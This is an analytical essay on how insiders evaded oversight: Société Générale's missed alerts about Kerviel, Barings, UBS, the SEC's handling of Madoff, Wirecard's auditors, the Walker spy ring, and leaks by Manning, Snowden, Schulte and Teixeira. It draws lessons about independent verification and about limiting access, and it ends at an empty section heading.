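Press accounts say Société Générale missed 74, 75 or 93 alerts about Kerviel. The inspectors' final report lists 74. The table in their interim findings, published with the bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), adds up to 75, and the inspectors later revised several entries. Neither document supports the figure of 93. The inspectors defined an alert as an email exchange that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 of the 74 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10 to it.

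| Type of check | Alerts | What came up | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | Breached limits and sudden jumps in risk | Staff blamed recurring problems in recording trades, told Kerviel and his superiors, and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Trading records against accounts | 13 | Large gaps, one involving 74,000 DAX futures | Staff accepted Kerviel's corrections even when they were improbable, and superiors who heard of the problem did not react |
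| Trading records against settlement records | 10 | Trades with no named broker or counterparty | Staff followed procedure but did not test his explanations |
| Review of account balances | 7 | Swings of up to €54 billion | Staff checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Entry of trades | 6 | Missing paperwork, and a trade due to mature on a Saturday | Staff did not test his explanations or tell their superiors |
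| Comparison with Clickoptions' accounts | 5 | Differences in earnings of up to €1.1 billion | Staff accepted that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement and clearing | 4 | Rejected or unmatched trades | Staff were satisfied once somebody corrected or cancelled the trade |
| Exposure to counterparties | 2 | Very large exposures to two firms | Staff did not try to understand his explanation |
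| Brokers' fees | 1 | Kerviel himself asked why his fees were so high | Staff checked that the fees matched the invoices |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | Eight contracts with one small broker | This alert led to the discovery |

In most of these cases, somebody asked about a discrepancy, Kerviel or his assistant supplied an explanation, and the trade changed or disappeared. This removed the discrepancy and ended the query. The accounting firm PwC (2008), which reviewed the bank's controls for its board, wrote that staff had confused resolving discrepancies with checking whether the explanations were true. Kerviel varied his methods to avoid facing the same people repeatedly, and he supported his answers with seven forged emails. The inspectors found few cases of staff breaking the rules. The rules often did not require staff to verify an answer, or to inform a superior when the sums were huge.

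The people who handled the 74 alerts about Kerviel saw them separately, over about a year and a half and among queries about other traders, so the alerts looked less damning than they do in a list. The inspectors did not publish how many alerts an ordinary trader generated, but they did search the bank's trading divisions for people who resembled Kerviel. They looked for the same kinds of cancelled trade, little holiday taken, abnormal growth in profits and letters from exchanges. The search produced 315 people who needed closer examination. After interviews and checks on their trades, the inspectors concluded that none had used his methods. Signs like these are therefore weak evidence on their own, though the bank could easily follow them up by contacting the supposed counterparty.

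Some warnings came from outside and are not among the 74. In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange on which Kerviel traded, sent the bank two letters of inquiry. One question was about the purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The bank's compliance staff passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react. Fimat had begun investigating the rapid growth in business at the desk Kerviel used. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale, but Fimat's management thought this premature.

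Kerviel also avoided holidays. His department head raised this with him four times and accepted his explanations, in which he repeatedly cited his father's death. A long absence would have made it hard for him to replace false trades before they fell due, and questions about them might have gone to a colleague.

### How a capital calculation exposed him

At the end of 2007 Kerviel had no open futures position to hide, but he still had to hide most of the year's profit. He hid it with eight fictitious forwards (forwards are privately agreed contracts similar to futures). He first named Clickoptions as the counterparty, then in early January replaced it with a small outside broker, probably because the monthly comparison with Clickoptions was approaching.

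On 7 January the bank's risk staff saw an exposure to this broker so large that they suspected a mistake. An employee asked Kerviel about it, and he answered in trading jargon that she later admitted she had not understood. On 9 January he cancelled the eight contracts and asked his assistant to hide the profit with a temporary entry of almost €1.5 billion. The exposure disappeared, and the risk staff closed the matter the next day.

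This time Kerviel cancelled the contracts too late. The accounts department had received a copy of the records on 8 January and used it to calculate how much capital regulators would require the bank to hold against its risks. The result, on 15 January, was much higher than expected because the eight contracts had added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which the requirement depends. The employee who had questioned Kerviel a week earlier told the accountants that Kerviel had cancelled the contracts. But they still had to decide how to treat the contracts at the year's end, so they asked Kerviel what the contracts were, and they could not understand his answer either.

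On 17 January Kerviel learned that the problem was the lack of a collateral agreement requiring the broker to put up security. He then claimed that the real counterparty was a different firm. This reduced the figure to about €390 million, but the accountants now wanted a signed contract. The next morning they telephoned the equities division, although no procedure required it. An employee there went to Kerviel's desk and pressed him for an explanation, and Kerviel responded with a forged email from the second firm. At a meeting that evening somebody suggested calling a contact at the second firm. The call, on Saturday 19 January, showed that the trades did not exist, and on Sunday the bank discovered the €49 billion position.

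The contracts that exposed Kerviel concealed his profit from 2007. They were unrelated to the far larger bet he was building while the accountants questioned him. Société Générale sold that position over the next three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the hidden profit.

### What his superiors knew

Kerviel admitted the false trades but said his superiors had known what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. He also accused the bank of negligence for failing to detect the trades, the Mail & Guardian reported in 2008.

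The bank's own evidence supports part of Kerviel's accusation. Emails from November 2004 onwards show that his first manager knew he was making bets within the trading day that were unrelated to his job. PwC found that traders on his team regularly exceeded their limits, and smoothed their results or transferred them to each other. But Société Générale maintained that none of his superiors knew the size of the hidden positions or how he concealed them. The inspectors worked for the accused bank, and PwC relied on their work without investigating the fraud itself.

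The inspectors suspected that one colleague knew about Kerviel's fictitious trades. His trading assistant, whose department was supposed to check traders, had registered almost 15 per cent of them. On 31 December 2007 the assistant sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a value of €1,464,129,513, very close to the hidden profit. The criminal investigation prevented the inspectors from questioning the assistant about it, and they left the matter to the courts, where only Kerviel stood trial.

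In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data into a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. The judges did not accept that the bank had known about the fraud. An appeal court agreed in 2012. In 2014 France's highest court upheld the conviction but cancelled the damages, because the lower courts had not taken the bank's own faults into account. An appeal court in Versailles then held Kerviel only partly responsible for the loss and reduced the damages to €1 million. In 2016 an employment tribunal accepted that the bank had known about his conduct, but an appeal court overturned its ruling two years later. The judgments that still stand treat the bank as negligent but not as an accomplice.

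### Leeson at Barings and Adoboli at UBS

Unlike Kerviel, Nick Leeson mostly did not have to deceive record-keepers in other departments, because he ran both the trading and the settlement of trades at the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. The National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings* describes how this let him hide losses in an account numbered 88888. In the summer of 1994 internal auditors warned senior management in London that this combination of jobs was dangerous, but the bank left him in place because of his experience and his profits. By the end of December the account contained losses of S$373.9 million.

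The Singapore exchange, like Eurex, asked questions. According to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*, an official at the exchange wrote to Barings about account 88888 and a shortfall in its deposits. He complained that nobody at the subsidiary seemed to know anything about the account when Leeson was away. He also suspected Barings of breaking the exchange's rules by financing what was supposed to be a customer's account.

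Leeson's futures were real and needed cash, which London kept sending. His losses grew rapidly after the Kobe earthquake in January 1995 hit the Japanese market. He left Singapore on 23 February, and colleagues found the losses. Three days after he left, administrators took over the Barings parent company (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors*, 1995). The official inquiry was the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Three days after its publication, Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the causes it gave included Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" (Hansard, 1995).

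Kweku Adoboli lost $2.3 billion in 2011 trading exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares, at the Swiss bank UBS in London. UBS had reviewed its controls in 2008 because of Kerviel. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's financial regulator fined the bank, reports that the reviewers found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically over a long period. They did find that UBS's lists of cancelled and amended trades were ineffective for spotting abnormal patterns, and they suggested a specific review of the exchange-traded fund business.

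Adoboli's methods were close to Kerviel's. He entered fictitious fund trades with deferred settlement and booked false futures trades to a counterparty called "internal", for which the system did not require a matching entry. He also delayed entering real trades. By 2011 UBS had a computer system for reporting cancelled, amended and late trades to supervisors. Its reports on fund trades went to a man who no longer supervised the desk. Reporting on futures trades did not work until 26 August 2011, and after that the reports went only to the traders themselves.

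The desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers did not ask how. The desk exceeded its risk limits four times that summer. On one of those occasions, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them that they needed permission to exceed the limits. The FSA also found that the operations staff saw their job as helping traders to clear discrepancies, and that some hoped to become traders themselves. In August, accountants asked Adoboli about a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs. A risk committee discussed it and decided that no money was at risk. The questions continued into September, and on the 14th Adoboli admitted to an accountant by email that the trades were false.

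Kerviel, Leeson and Adoboli had all worked in the back or middle office before they traded, so they knew what the checkers looked at. For a while, each could satisfy queries about the bank's records by changing the records. They had much less control over what a counterparty remembered or an exchange's demand for cash. Adoboli confessed when he could not produce a counterparty.

### Whether they planned it

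Eddie George, the Governor of the Bank of England, called Leeson's conduct "a premeditated thing, developed over a long period of time and with great care". But the official inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives, according to The Independent. Leeson has said that he first used account 88888 to hide a junior colleague's mistake. This explanation is convenient for him, but he could have opened the account for that reason and then used it with great care for years.

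The evidence about Kerviel is better because the inspectors reconstructed his trades. Société Générale estimated his fraudulent profits at only €180,000 in 2005 and €1.8 million in 2006. The inspectors found no sign that he had stolen money, but he stood to gain through his bonus, which was €60,000 for 2006. He asked for €600,000 for 2007, and the bank agreed to half.

One common explanation for rogue trading is that a trader hides a loss and then takes bigger risks to win it back. This fits Kerviel only partly. Between late April and late June 2007, his false share trades showed an average profit of about €138 million, which suggests that he was covering losses. From August they showed an average loss of €442 million, so by then he was hiding gains, yet he still made his largest bet later.

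Adoboli testified at his trial that he began in 2008 by hiding a much smaller loss. The FSA's case against UBS covered only June to September 2011, so it cannot confirm his account.

There is no good evidence that any of the three intended at the outset to risk anything like the sums they eventually lost. If they didn't, better vetting when the banks hired them would probably have found nothing. But each of them made false records while the amounts were still small, so the losses weren't simply careless mistakes that got out of hand. Exceeding a limit was common on Kerviel's team, so only his false trades would have distinguished him from his colleagues. When his manager reprimanded him over the €10 million Allianz position in 2005, the manager did not find the entries Kerviel was using to hide it.

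## The Madoff and Wirecard frauds

Kerviel, Leeson and Adoboli hid their trades from employers who had staff assigned to check them. Bernard Madoff owned the firm he used for his fraud, and German prosecutors say the chief executive of Wirecard, a payments company, took part in its fraud. People at the top of a firm can overrule or replace the staff who check them, so outsiders such as regulators, auditors and investors have to do the checking. In both cases outsiders received detailed warnings for years but kept relying on documents from the people under suspicion.

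### How Madoff produced steady returns

Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, had two businesses in New York. One was a large, genuine market maker, which bought and sold shares for other brokers. In the other, he managed money for clients, many of whom came through feeder funds, which collect investors' money and hand it to another manager. This second business was a Ponzi scheme. Madoff did not make the trades he reported to clients, and when they wanted money back, he paid them with money that other clients had put in.

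Madoff called his strategy split-strike conversion. He claimed to buy a basket of large American shares and to limit its gains and losses with options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell at a set price. In fact, his staff looked up past share prices, picked trades that would have produced the steady returns he wanted, and printed statements showing those trades.

Many investment managers keep their clients' shares at a separate bank, called a custodian, which sends the clients its own statements. Madoff's firm was its own custodian, so his clients had nothing to compare his statements with. His auditor was a tiny suburban accounting firm, and the accountant who handled the audits later pleaded guilty to fraud.

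### Why Markopolos thought the strategy was impossible

Harry Markopolos managed money in Boston for a competitor of Madoff. He studied Madoff's strategy and concluded that it could not produce the returns Madoff claimed.

Suppose a share index stands at 100. A manager buys the shares in it, sells the right to buy them at 102, and uses the proceeds to buy the right to sell them at 98. If the index rises to 110, the manager gains 2. If it falls to 90, the manager loses 2. The options limit losses but do not remove them, so a fund run this way should lose a little in most months when the index falls. Madoff's feeder funds reported hardly any losing months in more than a decade. He said that he moved into cash before the market fell, but nobody else could time the market so well.

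Another problem was that the Chicago exchange where Madoff said he bought his options did not trade nearly enough of them to cover the billions of dollars of shares he claimed to be protecting. He could in theory have bought them privately from banks, but no bank seemed to have taken the other side of such enormous trades.

Markopolos sent versions of this argument to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the last version was called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed 29 red flags. He had no inside information. His calculations showed that Madoff's description of the business was false, but not what the business really was. He thought a Ponzi scheme highly likely, but he also considered front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just ahead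 of his customers' orders. Front-running is also illegal, but it involves real trades.

### The complaints and what the SEC did

After Madoff's scheme collapsed, the SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, investigated how the agency had handled Madoff. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) counted six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008, treating the three versions of Markopolos's complaint as one.

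The 1992 complaint concerned an associate of Madoff who offered "100%" safe investments and placed all the money with Madoff. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager wrote that Madoff's returns had shown no correlation with the stock market in over ten years. In April 2004 SEC staff examining another firm found emails in which its employees worked out, step by step, that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. In October 2005 an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote that he suspected a scheme "on a massive scale". In December 2006 a "concerned citizen" accused Madoff of mixing a dead client's fortune with his firm's money, and in March 2008 the same person added that Madoff kept two sets of records. The 2003 and 2004 complaints and those from Markopolos included reasoning the SEC could have tested.

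The SEC responded to these complaints with three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's money management. The 1992 examination and investigation focused on the associate. The SEC made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, but apparently did not consider that Madoff might have repaid them with other clients' money.

Offices in Washington and New York then examined Madoff in 2004 and 2005. Both looked mainly for front-running, the Washington team because that was its area of expertise. Neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it to the New York team. He told the New York examiners that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". When he said that he had stopped using options in January 2004, they dropped the subject, although his claim contradicted what they had read about his strategy.

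The third version of Markopolos's complaint prompted the last investigation, which began in 2006. The staff were sceptical of the complaint almost from the start and turned down his offers of more evidence. They caught Madoff in lies but spent most of their effort on deciding whether he should register as an investment adviser.

According to the experts Kotz hired, the most important step in checking for a Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. The SEC came close to doing this five times.

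| When | Independent source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Depository Trust Company, which records brokers' holdings of American shares | Examiners wanted its records but got them from Madoff |
| December 2003 | The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which oversaw brokers | Examiners drafted a request for trading data but did not send it, because the data would take too long to review |
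| May 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades in London | Barclays found no recent trades in his account and pointed to a British affiliate; nobody contacted the affiliate |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | NASD | It reported that Madoff held no options on the date in question; nobody followed this up |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | Madoff's supposed European counterparties | Staff drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

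### What the check would have shown

The consultants FTI later carried out the missing check for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They examined 14 stocks that Madoff claimed to have traded over four days in March 2005 for two feeder funds managed by Kingate. For every stock on every day, the Kingate statements showed more trading than Madoff's whole firm had reported to NASDAQ. On 14 March, for example, the statements showed trades in 1,643,600 Oracle shares, while the firm had reported about 136,850.

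The depository's records were even simpler to use. Madoff's paperwork for another feeder fund, Fairfield, listed 35,682,300 shares in the same 14 companies on 26 January 2005, but the depository's records showed his firm holding 90,200.

Madoff could answer that American data would not include his trades, because he told examiners that he made them in Europe before the American markets opened. FTI thought the European market in American shares was much too small for this. The SEC would still have needed to ask European regulators to be sure, but it would have had a strong reason to ask.

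Madoff's clients could not have done this check themselves. The SEC Office of Inspector General pointed out that the SEC had access to the trading data, but the feeder funds and their auditors did not. Several private firms still decided not to invest because they did not believe what Madoff said about his strategy, even though they could not prove that he was a fraud.

### Why the examiners did not press Madoff

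Markopolos told Congress that the SEC had shown "a combination of incompetence and an unwillingness to take on a major player", according to ABC News' *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC* (2009). There is plenty of evidence of incompetence. The examination teams were inexperienced and often unsupervised. The New York team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the feeder funds. Both teams accepted Madoff's implausible answers.

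The evidence that Madoff's status protected him is weaker. He had served on SEC advisory committees, and an SEC official who had worked on examinations later married his niece. But the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that this relationship or any other improper connection influenced the SEC's work, or that senior officials interfered. Examiners may still have given Madoff the benefit of the doubt because he was eminent, without anybody telling them to. To test this, we would need to know how the same teams treated obscure brokers who gave equally bad answers.

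Madoff's clean record from the SEC's examinations helped him raise money, although the SEC had never confirmed any of the trades he claimed to make for his clients. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had already examined him, and some found this reassuring.

The financial crisis ended the scheme in late 2008, when clients asked to withdraw more money than Madoff had left. He confessed to his sons, who reported him, and FBI agents arrested him on 11 December. His clients' statements showed $64.8 billion, most of which was invented profit. The clients had lost roughly $20 billion of the money they had put in. Markopolos said that the SEC could have stopped Madoff in 2000, when the fraud was under $7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*.

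### Wirecard's partners and trustee accounts

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for online shops. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, partner firms handled payments on its behalf and owed it a commission. The three main partners were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. They accounted for much of Wirecard's reported revenue and most of its reported profit.

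Wirecard also said that much of this commission stayed in bank accounts controlled by a trustee, as security in case shoppers demanded refunds. This explained why such a profitable company had to keep borrowing. By 2020 the trustee accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion.

An auditor could have tested the story by looking for the shops, the payments or the money. But the evidence for all of these came from Wirecard, its partners or the trustee.

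### The warnings and the German regulator

The journalist Dan McCrum began questioning Wirecard's accounts in the Financial Times in 2015. The following year a group of short sellers, investors who profit if a share price falls, accused the company of money laundering in material they published under the name Zatarra. The German financial regulator, BaFin, investigated the short sellers for market manipulation.

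In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, began an internal inquiry after a colleague told him about forged contracts. An outside law firm found signs of forgery. Managers at headquarters took control of the inquiry, and Gill lost his job. He took his documents to the Financial Times, which began publishing the allegations in January 2019.

In February BaFin banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, saying market confidence was at risk. Some investors took the ban as a sign that the regulator believed the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two Financial Times journalists, whom it suspected of collusion. It had some reason for suspicion, because short sellers profit from alarming news and some spread false stories, but their motives had no bearing on whether the contracts were forged. Prosecutors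 dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

Wirecard itself sued the newspaper, and private investigators watched its critics. The company also had political support. During a visit to Beijing in September 2019, Angela Merkel, then Chancellor, raised Wirecard's plans to enter the Chinese market.

Meanwhile reporters, who had no legal powers, were checking the partners' business. In the Philippines they went to the address of one supposed partner and found the home of a retired seaman and his family. In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents that listed customers of the Dubai partner. When reporters contacted those customers, many said they had never heard of the partner.

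### EY, KPMG and the missing money

The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for every year from 2009 to 2018. The Financial Times reported after the collapse that for three years EY had not asked the bank in Singapore directly whether it held the trustee accounts. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

After the October 2019 article, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to carry out a special audit and answer its critics. During the audit, a new trustee in Manila took over, and the money supposedly moved from Singapore to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it had not received the evidence it needed about the trustee accounts and could not say whether the partners' revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive, presented the findings as a vindication.

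EY then had to decide whether to approve the accounts for 2019. In June the two Philippine banks said that documents showing Wirecard's money were forged and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. Braun resigned the next day. On 22 June the company said the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

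EY, Wirecard's auditor, called the fraud elaborate, with many parties involved in several countries, and said that even a very thorough audit might not uncover such collusion. The fraud did involve a lot of forgery, but asking a bank whether an account exists is an ordinary part of an audit. The fraud began to collapse soon after the banks gave a clear answer. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other organisations of public interest.

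### The trial of Markus Braun

The trial of Braun and two other former managers began in Munich on 8 December 2022. Prosecutors say the defendants and others invented revenue for years so banks would keep lending to a company that was losing money. They put the damage at €3 billion. In February 2025 the judges tried to shorten the trial by concentrating on the ten most important charges, but new questions kept coming up, according to dpa-AFX's *Terminprobleme* (2026).

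The trial was still going on in December 2026. The court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the verdict might be delayed again, according to *Wirecard*, a report by the news agency dpa from the 298th day of the hearings. The report puts the missing money at €1.7 billion, slightly less than the figure Wirecard announced.

Braun accepts that there was large-scale fraud but says he took no part in it and knew nothing about it. He says the partners' business was real and a group around Jan Marsalek, another management board member, secretly diverted the profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this speculation. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reported him as saying that the court had found no sign that the business existed or that anybody had diverted profits from it.

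If the business did not exist, there were no profits for Marsalek to steal, and Braun's account is wrong. But this alone would not prove that Braun knew, because somebody could have deceived him about the business too. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's operations in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. He is also a defendant and may be hoping for a lighter sentence, so his testimony needs support from other evidence. The third defendant, the former chief accountant, also denies taking part.

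Braun kept most of his fortune in Wirecard shares and lost it in the collapse. An honest chief executive who believed in his company might have done this, but so might a dishonest one who knew that selling would alarm the market. The judges have said repeatedly that they do not believe him, and he has been in custody since July 2020.

### Marsalek and Russian intelligence

Marsalek oversaw Wirecard's business in Asia. On 19 June 2020, the day after Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm that the money existed, he flew from Austria to Belarus on a private jet. He has not stood trial, and journalists have traced him to Moscow.

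The strongest evidence that Marsalek worked with Russian intelligence comes from a criminal case in London. Police found tens of thousands of messages between him and Orlin Roussev, who led a group of Bulgarians that followed journalists and opponents of the Russian government. In the messages, Marsalek discussed targets and gave Roussev tasks. Roussev pleaded guilty to spying for Russia, and in 2025 a court sentenced him and five others. Their offences began in August 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

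There is less evidence about Marsalek's time at Wirecard. Der Spiegel and other news organisations reported in 2024 that the GRU had recruited him about ten years earlier. They relied on travel records, leaked messages and interviews, and no court has tested the claim. There is no good public evidence that Russia planned the fraud or profited from it, and his recruitment, if it happened, would not show that it did.

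### Who could have checked

The SEC could have demanded the records that would have exposed Madoff, and it failed mostly because it did not look. BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but treated the parent as a technology company. Checks on the parent's accounts began with a small private panel that had no power to compel answers. BaFin asked this panel to examine Wirecard in February 2019, and the panel had not finished when the company collapsed. The law limited what BaFin could find out about the accounts, but it did not require BaFin to treat the company's critics as the main suspects.

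EY could not force a bank in Singapore to talk to it. It could, however, refuse to approve the accounts until the bank replied.

In both cases, some documents looked independent but had come through the people under suspicion. The SEC got the depository's records from Madoff in 1992, and EY got evidence about bank accounts from a trustee. An independent source is useful only if the overseer contacts it directly, and even then it matters whom they contact. The two Philippine banks took action against junior employees over the forged documents, so a letter from someone inside a bank was not enough to rely on.

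These checks look obvious now partly because we know which firms were frauds. The SEC receives many complaints, and Kotz did not say how many equally detailed ones turned out to be wrong. But even if the SEC thought Markopolos was probably mistaken, it could have asked the depository how many shares Madoff held.

KPMG had much the same difficulty as EY, since the people with the evidence would not hand it over. It reported that it could not confirm the revenue, which did not require proving fraud. Two months later EY also declined to vouch for the money, and Wirecard collapsed a week after that.

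## Junior technical staff with far-reaching access

Madoff's power came from owning his firm. Other insiders have had very little authority but far-reaching access, because they looked after machines or records that everybody else depended on. John Walker was a US Navy warrant officer who ran radio communications. He did not command a ship or decide policy, but over about 17 years he and a friend sold Moscow the means to read the Navy's secret messages.

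### John Walker and the Navy's keys

When Walker first went to the Soviet embassy in Washington, he brought a list of the next month's settings for the KL-47, an American cipher machine. According to USNI News (2014), the KGB chief there compared the list's markings and format with papers from another spy and concluded it was genuine.

A cipher machine scrambles messages according to its settings, called the key, and a machine with the same key unscrambles them. Everyone on a radio network has to use the same key at the same time. If a network changes its key daily and sends 300 messages a day, a list of one month's keys would be enough to unscramble about 9,000 messages, including any an enemy had recorded earlier in the month but could not read.

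The designers of these machines assumed that an enemy would eventually get hold of one. The KL-7, another machine from the same period, was meant to resist attack even if its technical details leaked (Rijmenants, 2025). This precaution was sensible, because in January 1968 North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and with it the most widely used American code machine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the armed services believed that Moscow still could not read their messages without the key lists. They were right, but this meant that the secrecy of the messages depended on the lists, which radio rooms throughout the fleet needed.

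In *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, Schneier quotes an abstract by Laura Heath, an Army major who studied one of the systems Walker betrayed. That system carried all of the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea, and Heath asked why it had been completely defenceless against one sailor. It was defenceless partly because Walker's job required him to handle the keys. The Navy couldn't simply have taken them away from him, but it could have made sure that nobody handled them alone.

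Walker's spy ring lasted nearly two decades, which accounts of the case often mistake for the length of his own spying. Smith (1997) writes in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that Walker sold material from at least 1967 until he left the Navy in 1976. Jerry Whitworth, a communications specialist Walker had recruited, continued until he retired in 1984. The FBI arrested both men in 1985, along with Walker's son and brother.

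A KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, said Walker's information had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith thinks far more were available to the Soviets. But nobody outside Moscow knows which ones they read, and many were probably months old by the time they deciphered them.

The Navy saw signs that something was wrong. Soviet ships kept turning up at the right time and place to watch its exercises, and from the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, sometimes wondered privately whether the Navy's communications were secure. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines instead. These explanations were plausible, and replacing the ciphers across the fleet would have been very expensive. Smith points out that replacing them also would not have worked, because Walker and Whitworth would have sold the new keys too.

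### What four later insiders could reach

Computer networks later gave junior staff access to far more material than they could have carried out of a radio room. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira all used such access to disclose American secrets.

| Insider | Job | What the job required | What the systems allowed | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Studying threats in her brigade's area | Reports from two wars, and American diplomatic cables from around the world | About 5 months, to May 2010 |
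| Edward Snowden | Contract systems administrator, later an analyst, at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii | Maintaining systems and moving files between servers | Documents from across the NSA and other agencies, and colleagues' personal network folders | About 11 months, to June 2013 |
| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer | Writing hacking tools | Backups of the whole archive of such tools | Almost 11 months, to March 2017 |
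| Jack Teixeira | Computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard | Keeping his unit's networks running | Top-secret intelligence on Ukraine and many other subjects | More than a year, to April 2023 |

Manning's wide access was largely intentional. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators criticised American agencies for keeping information from one another, and the government put much more of it on shared networks. An analyst in Iraq might occasionally need a cable from an embassy in a neighbouring country, but was unlikely to need the quarter of a million cables from around the world that the network allowed Manning to copy.

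According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), Snowden's job included moving large amounts of data between servers, so his downloads did not set off the NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic. He also used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' folders and got several colleagues to give him their credentials. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned.

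The CIA had protected its main office network fairly well, but Schulte worked on a separate one for developers. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users of that network shared administrator passwords, could access old data indefinitely, and were not monitored. The network still met all the agency's requirements at the time. The report blamed a culture in which the developers put building weapons ahead of protecting them.

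Teixeira's unit encouraged its technicians to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The Air Force Inspector General, who investigated the unit, concluded that the briefings included more secret material than the technicians needed for this. The briefings also made it harder for anyone to question whether a technician had a good reason to be reading intelligence. On night shifts, a few people looked after the building with little supervision, and nobody monitored what they printed.

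A technician can often repair a system without reading the data on it, so an institution can separate repair access from access to the data, though doing so costs money and slows repairs. Companies that give AI agents broad access to their files face a similar choice.

### The warning signs

Supervisors had noticed problems with all four. Manning overturned a table during a counselling session in December 2009, and other soldiers had to restrain her. In May 2010 she hit a colleague. A sergeant had recorded concerns about her mental state, but she kept her clearance and went on working with secret material until that assault. These signs of distress were good reasons to get her help and perhaps to move her to other work, but they were poor evidence that she was leaking documents, since many distressed soldiers never leak anything.

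Snowden had a poor record at the CIA, where he worked before becoming an NSA contractor. One CIA supervisor counselled him six times in about six months. In 2010 the CIA refused him access for a new contract because of an entry in a shared security database. The NSA had checked that database in 2009, before the entry appeared, and did not learn of it. The investigators who rechecked his background in 2011 also missed the problem. They did not speak to his CIA supervisors, and their only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend, both of whom he had suggested.

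The House Intelligence Committee emphasises that Snowden argued by email with NSA managers about a software update in June 2012, a few weeks before he began his mass downloads. He apologised, and a manager accepted the apology. Such an argument is a very weak warning sign. A stronger one came later that year, when another administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive held far more data than most people's and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

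Schulte's managers had stronger evidence and acted on it. SecureWorld (2024) reports that he lost his administrator privileges after an internal dispute in 2016. Connected to India's *Ex-CIA employee sentenced to 40 years in prison* reports that he then restored privileges the agency had revoked, and that managers caught and warned him. The managers had judged the risk correctly, but they did not make sure they had removed all his access, and on 20 April 2016 he used what remained to copy the archive.

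Teixeira's superiors also knew of problems with how he handled classified intelligence. In September 2022 they saw him taking notes on it and told him to stop. In October they ordered him to stop exploring intelligence he did not need. In January 2023 a sergeant again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. The Inspector General found that a few members of the unit knew most of this and deliberately did not report it in full, because they feared security officials would overreact. A full report would probably have ended the leaks months earlier.

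The Washington Times (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, including the commander of Teixeira's wing, and that investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the disclosures. The supervisors did know he was reading secrets without a good reason, which was enough to justify restricting his access.

Monitoring did not expose any of the four leaks. A former hacker reported Manning to the authorities after she confided in him online. The NSA, the CIA and the Air Force learned of the other three after the material became public. Teixeira's searches, like Hanssen's, left records that investigators could read afterwards.

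Their thefts were discovered much sooner than Walker's, mostly because leakers want the public to read what they take. The CIA task force acknowledged that if Schulte had secretly given the data to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known about the theft. The task force thought the same was true of most data on the agency's specialised systems.

### Documents opened, taken and published

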